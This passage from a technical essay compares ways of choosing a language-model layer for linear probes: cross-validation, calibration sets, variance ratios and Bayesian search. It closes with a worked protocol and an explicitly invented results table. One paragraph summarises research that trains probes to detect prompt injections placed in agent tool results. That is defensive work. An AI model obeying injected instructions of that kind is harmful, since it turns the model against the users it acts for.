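Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that people who only want a good classifier can usually use ordinary ("flat") cross-validation instead of nested cross-validation. They compared the two methods on 115 two-class datasets, using each to choose among 12 types of classifier with settings to tune. The methods picked the same type 62% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance, and 71% of the time when choosing among only the three strongest types. When the methods disagreed, their picks usually had nearly the same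 accuracy on new data, and the average difference was smaller than the ordinary error in estimating accuracy.

The case is even stronger for choosing a layer with one type of probe. The final choice then comes from ordinary cross-validation on all the available data, so nested cross-validation changes the score the researcher reports but not the layer they use.

That score still matters. Wainer and Cawley accept that the flat score is too high, but argue that a bias of similar size in every candidate leaves their order unchanged. If every layer-selected probe scores two points too high, the bank can still pick the right one, but it will overestimate that probe's performance by two points.

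The bias can also differ between candidates. Gradient boosting, which had one more setting to tune than its closest rivals, ranked first on average by the flat scores and third by the nested ones. This problem is worse when comparing the best of 32 layers with the last layer alone. Wainer and Cawley say their results don't apply to scientists who want to show that one method beats another. They also tested no text classification datasets and no classifiers with more than three settings to tune.

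### A separate calibration set

With more labels, a researcher can train one probe per layer and set some labels aside for choosing the layer. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of open models. They trained the probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. On the test set, however, they reported the average probability that the probe gave to correct answers. A probe that gave every answer a probability of 1 would score perfectly on that measure, and the layer with the highest AUROC may not score highest on it. It makes more sense to choose the layer and report results by the same measure.

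A separate set is useful mainly because it can come from a different source than the training data, which can reveal that a probe has learned the wrong feature. Dong and colleagues had data suited to this. They trained probes on eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The training data covered eight combinations of task environment, attack and agent instructions. The strictest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new.

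The best layers had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on that test, but Dong and colleagues say they picked each layer by its score on the same data. For practical use, they suggest choosing the layer with a small held-out calibration set, but they don't test how well that works. Picking layers on the test data probably raised their scores only slightly. For one model, GLM-5.2, the strict test has 22,691 examples, so even picking the best of 78 equally good layers with independent errors would add only about 0.005. The true figure could be larger, since the examples come from only 16 combinations.

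Their results show why a small set may not be enough to find the best layer. The best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 7 of 24 in the 2B model of the same family, 18 of 64 in the 27B model and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. The signal usually covered several neighbouring layers, but how many depended on the test. In Qwen3-8B, layers 23 to 26 of 36 gave the best overall results when probes were trained on English and tested on Chinese and vice versa. Considered on its own, the English-trained probe scored highest on Chinese text at layer 2 and was less stable in the middle layers. A researcher who calibrated only on Chinese text could have chosen layer 2 and missed the layers that work in both directions.

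With a set of 100 examples, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.027, so the set can rule out a layer that scores 0.80 but can't reliably separate layers that differ by 0.01. The labels might also be more useful for training the probe. With Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on 256 examples reached 0.909 on the strict test, while the probe at layer 25 trained on about 32,000 examples reached 0.975.

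### The ratio of between-class to within-class variance

Some researchers choose a layer without training any probes. They measure how far apart the class averages are compared with the spread inside each class. One way to write this ratio for layer $\ell$ is

$$R_\ell = \frac{\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all *n* hidden states, $\mu_c$ is the average of the $n_c$ states in class *c*, and $c(i)$ is the class of example *i*. The method needs labels, but they can come from the training set.

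In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a ratio, which they adopted from Bürger and colleagues' 2024 work on truth directions. They computed it for true and false statements on six topics, including plain and negated statements and statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaked at layer 12 (counting from 0). In Llama-2-7B, it peaked only for statements about Spanish translations, with little separation on the other five topics, so the choice of layer for that model rested on one topic.

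Even a clear peak can be misleading. At the layers chosen this way, probes trained on plain statements beat chance on negated ones for four of the six topics in Llama-3.1-8B and for none in Llama-2-7B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the weaker models don't represent truth consistently. But Poulis and colleagues found that layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B is in the middle of a shift from ranking negated statements in reverse to ranking them correctly. A slightly later layer might have passed the same test.

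The ratio also counts variation that a probe can ignore. Suppose the averages of two equally large classes are at +1 and −1 along one direction at both layer A and layer B. At layer A, the standard deviation within each class is 0.5 along that direction, and all the other directions together have a variance of 10. At layer B, the standard deviation is 1 and the other directions have a total variance of 1. The ratio is 1/10.25, or 0.10, at layer A and 1/2 at layer B. A well-trained probe that ignores the other directions is right 97.7% of the time at layer A and 84.1% at layer B, so choosing the layer with the higher ratio would give the less accurate probe.

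Measuring the ratio only along the direction that best separates the classes would solve this problem. Sadeghi and Becker use such a direction, the Fisher discriminant. But finding it means fitting a probe, and when there are fewer examples than dimensions, the result again needs checking on held-out data. Training a linear probe takes little compute, so using the variance ratio instead saves little.

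### Automatic search

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, chose the layer by Bayesian optimization. This method fits a smooth curve with an uncertainty band to the scores measured so far, tries the layer with the largest expected improvement over the best score, and updates the curve. They started from three random layers and made five updates, each time training a small nonlinear probe and scoring it on validation data. The search ended at layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen model has only 28 layers, so "layer 29" may be the output of the last layer, with the embedding counted as layer 1.

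Liang and Wang call the result a global optimum but don't compare it with a full sweep. They also prove that the search approaches the best layer as the number of steps grows without limit, but in a 32-layer model, trying every layer finds the best one in 32 steps.

For an ordinary linear probe, the search saves almost no compute, because most of the compute usually goes into the single pass through the model that produces every layer's hidden states. The search trains eight probes instead of 32, but it has to train most of them in sequence, because each choice depends on the earlier scores. A full sweep can train all 32 at once, and it gives a score for every layer.

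A search makes more sense when the states don't fit on disk. Saving the states for every token of 10,000 texts with 500 tokens each, at 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions, takes about 1.3 terabytes. A search can also help if each probe takes hours to train, or if the training changes the model, making saved states outdated. Even then, a grid of five to eight evenly spaced layers is simpler and doesn't depend on how well a smooth curve fits noisy scores.

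### A worked protocol for 500 labelled examples

Suppose the bank has only 500 labelled emails, half of them complaints, and one model with 32 layers. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the plan before training anything: the candidate layers (all 32), the token to read, the measure (AUROC) and the rule for ties.
2. Group the emails by customer and put whole groups with about 150 emails into the test set. About 350 remain for development. Both parts should include some misleading messages, such as the apology that mentions being "charged twice".
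3. Run five-fold cross-validation on the 350 emails at every layer, again keeping each customer in one fold. This takes 160 probes. If the bank also wants to choose among five penalty strengths, it tries them in the same loop, which makes 800.
4. Find the layers that are tied with the best one, and take the tied layer closest to 60% of the depth.
5. Train one probe at that layer on all 350 emails and run it on the test set once.

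To apply the tie rule, the bank subtracts each layer's score from the best-scoring layer's score in each of the five folds. The standard deviation of a layer's five differences, divided by √5, is a rough standard error. A layer is tied with the best one if its average difference is no larger than one standard error. Sadeghi and Becker define a plateau in a similar way when they compare directions within a layer. The standard error is probably somewhat too small, because the folds share most of their training data.

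Here are some invented results:

| Layer | Cross-validated AUROC | Gap to the top layer | Standard error of the gap | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.702 | 0.232 | 0.021 | No |
| 8 | 0.815 | 0.119 | 0.015 | No |
| 12 | 0.893 | 0.041 | 0.010 | No |
| 16 | 0.924 | 0.010 | 0.007 | No |
| 18 | 0.929 | 0.005 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 19 | 0.930 | 0.004 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.928 | 0.006 | 0.007 | Yes |
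| 22 | 0.934 | 0 | – | Yes |
| 24 | 0.927 | 0.007 | 0.005 | No |
| 28 | 0.908 | 0.026 | 0.008 | No |
| 32 | 0.881 | 0.053 | 0.011 | No |

Layer 22 has the highest score, but layer 19 is tied with it and is closest to 60% of the depth (19.2), so the bank uses layer 19. Choosing the earliest tied layer would also have been harmless here, but it is risky when many layers have near-perfect scores.

Suppose the test AUROC is 0.92. With 150 emails, its standard error is about 0.023, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.97. If that is too wide, the bank can replace the fixed test set with nested cross-validation on all 500 emails, applying the same tie rule inside each outer fold. The standard error then falls to about 0.013. To get a probe for use, the bank repeats steps 3 and 4 on all 500 emails and trains the probe at the resulting layer.

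The bank reports the test AUROC of 0.92 for layer 19 as its estimate of performance. It also shows the cross-validated scores of all 32 layers, with their spread across folds, and labels them as the scores it used to choose the layer. Readers can then see that layers 18 to 22 are about equally good and that the last layer scores about 0.05 lower. If the bank also plots test scores for the other layers, it should do so only after choosing layer 19, and it should keep layer 19 as its result even if layer 22 scores higher on the test set.
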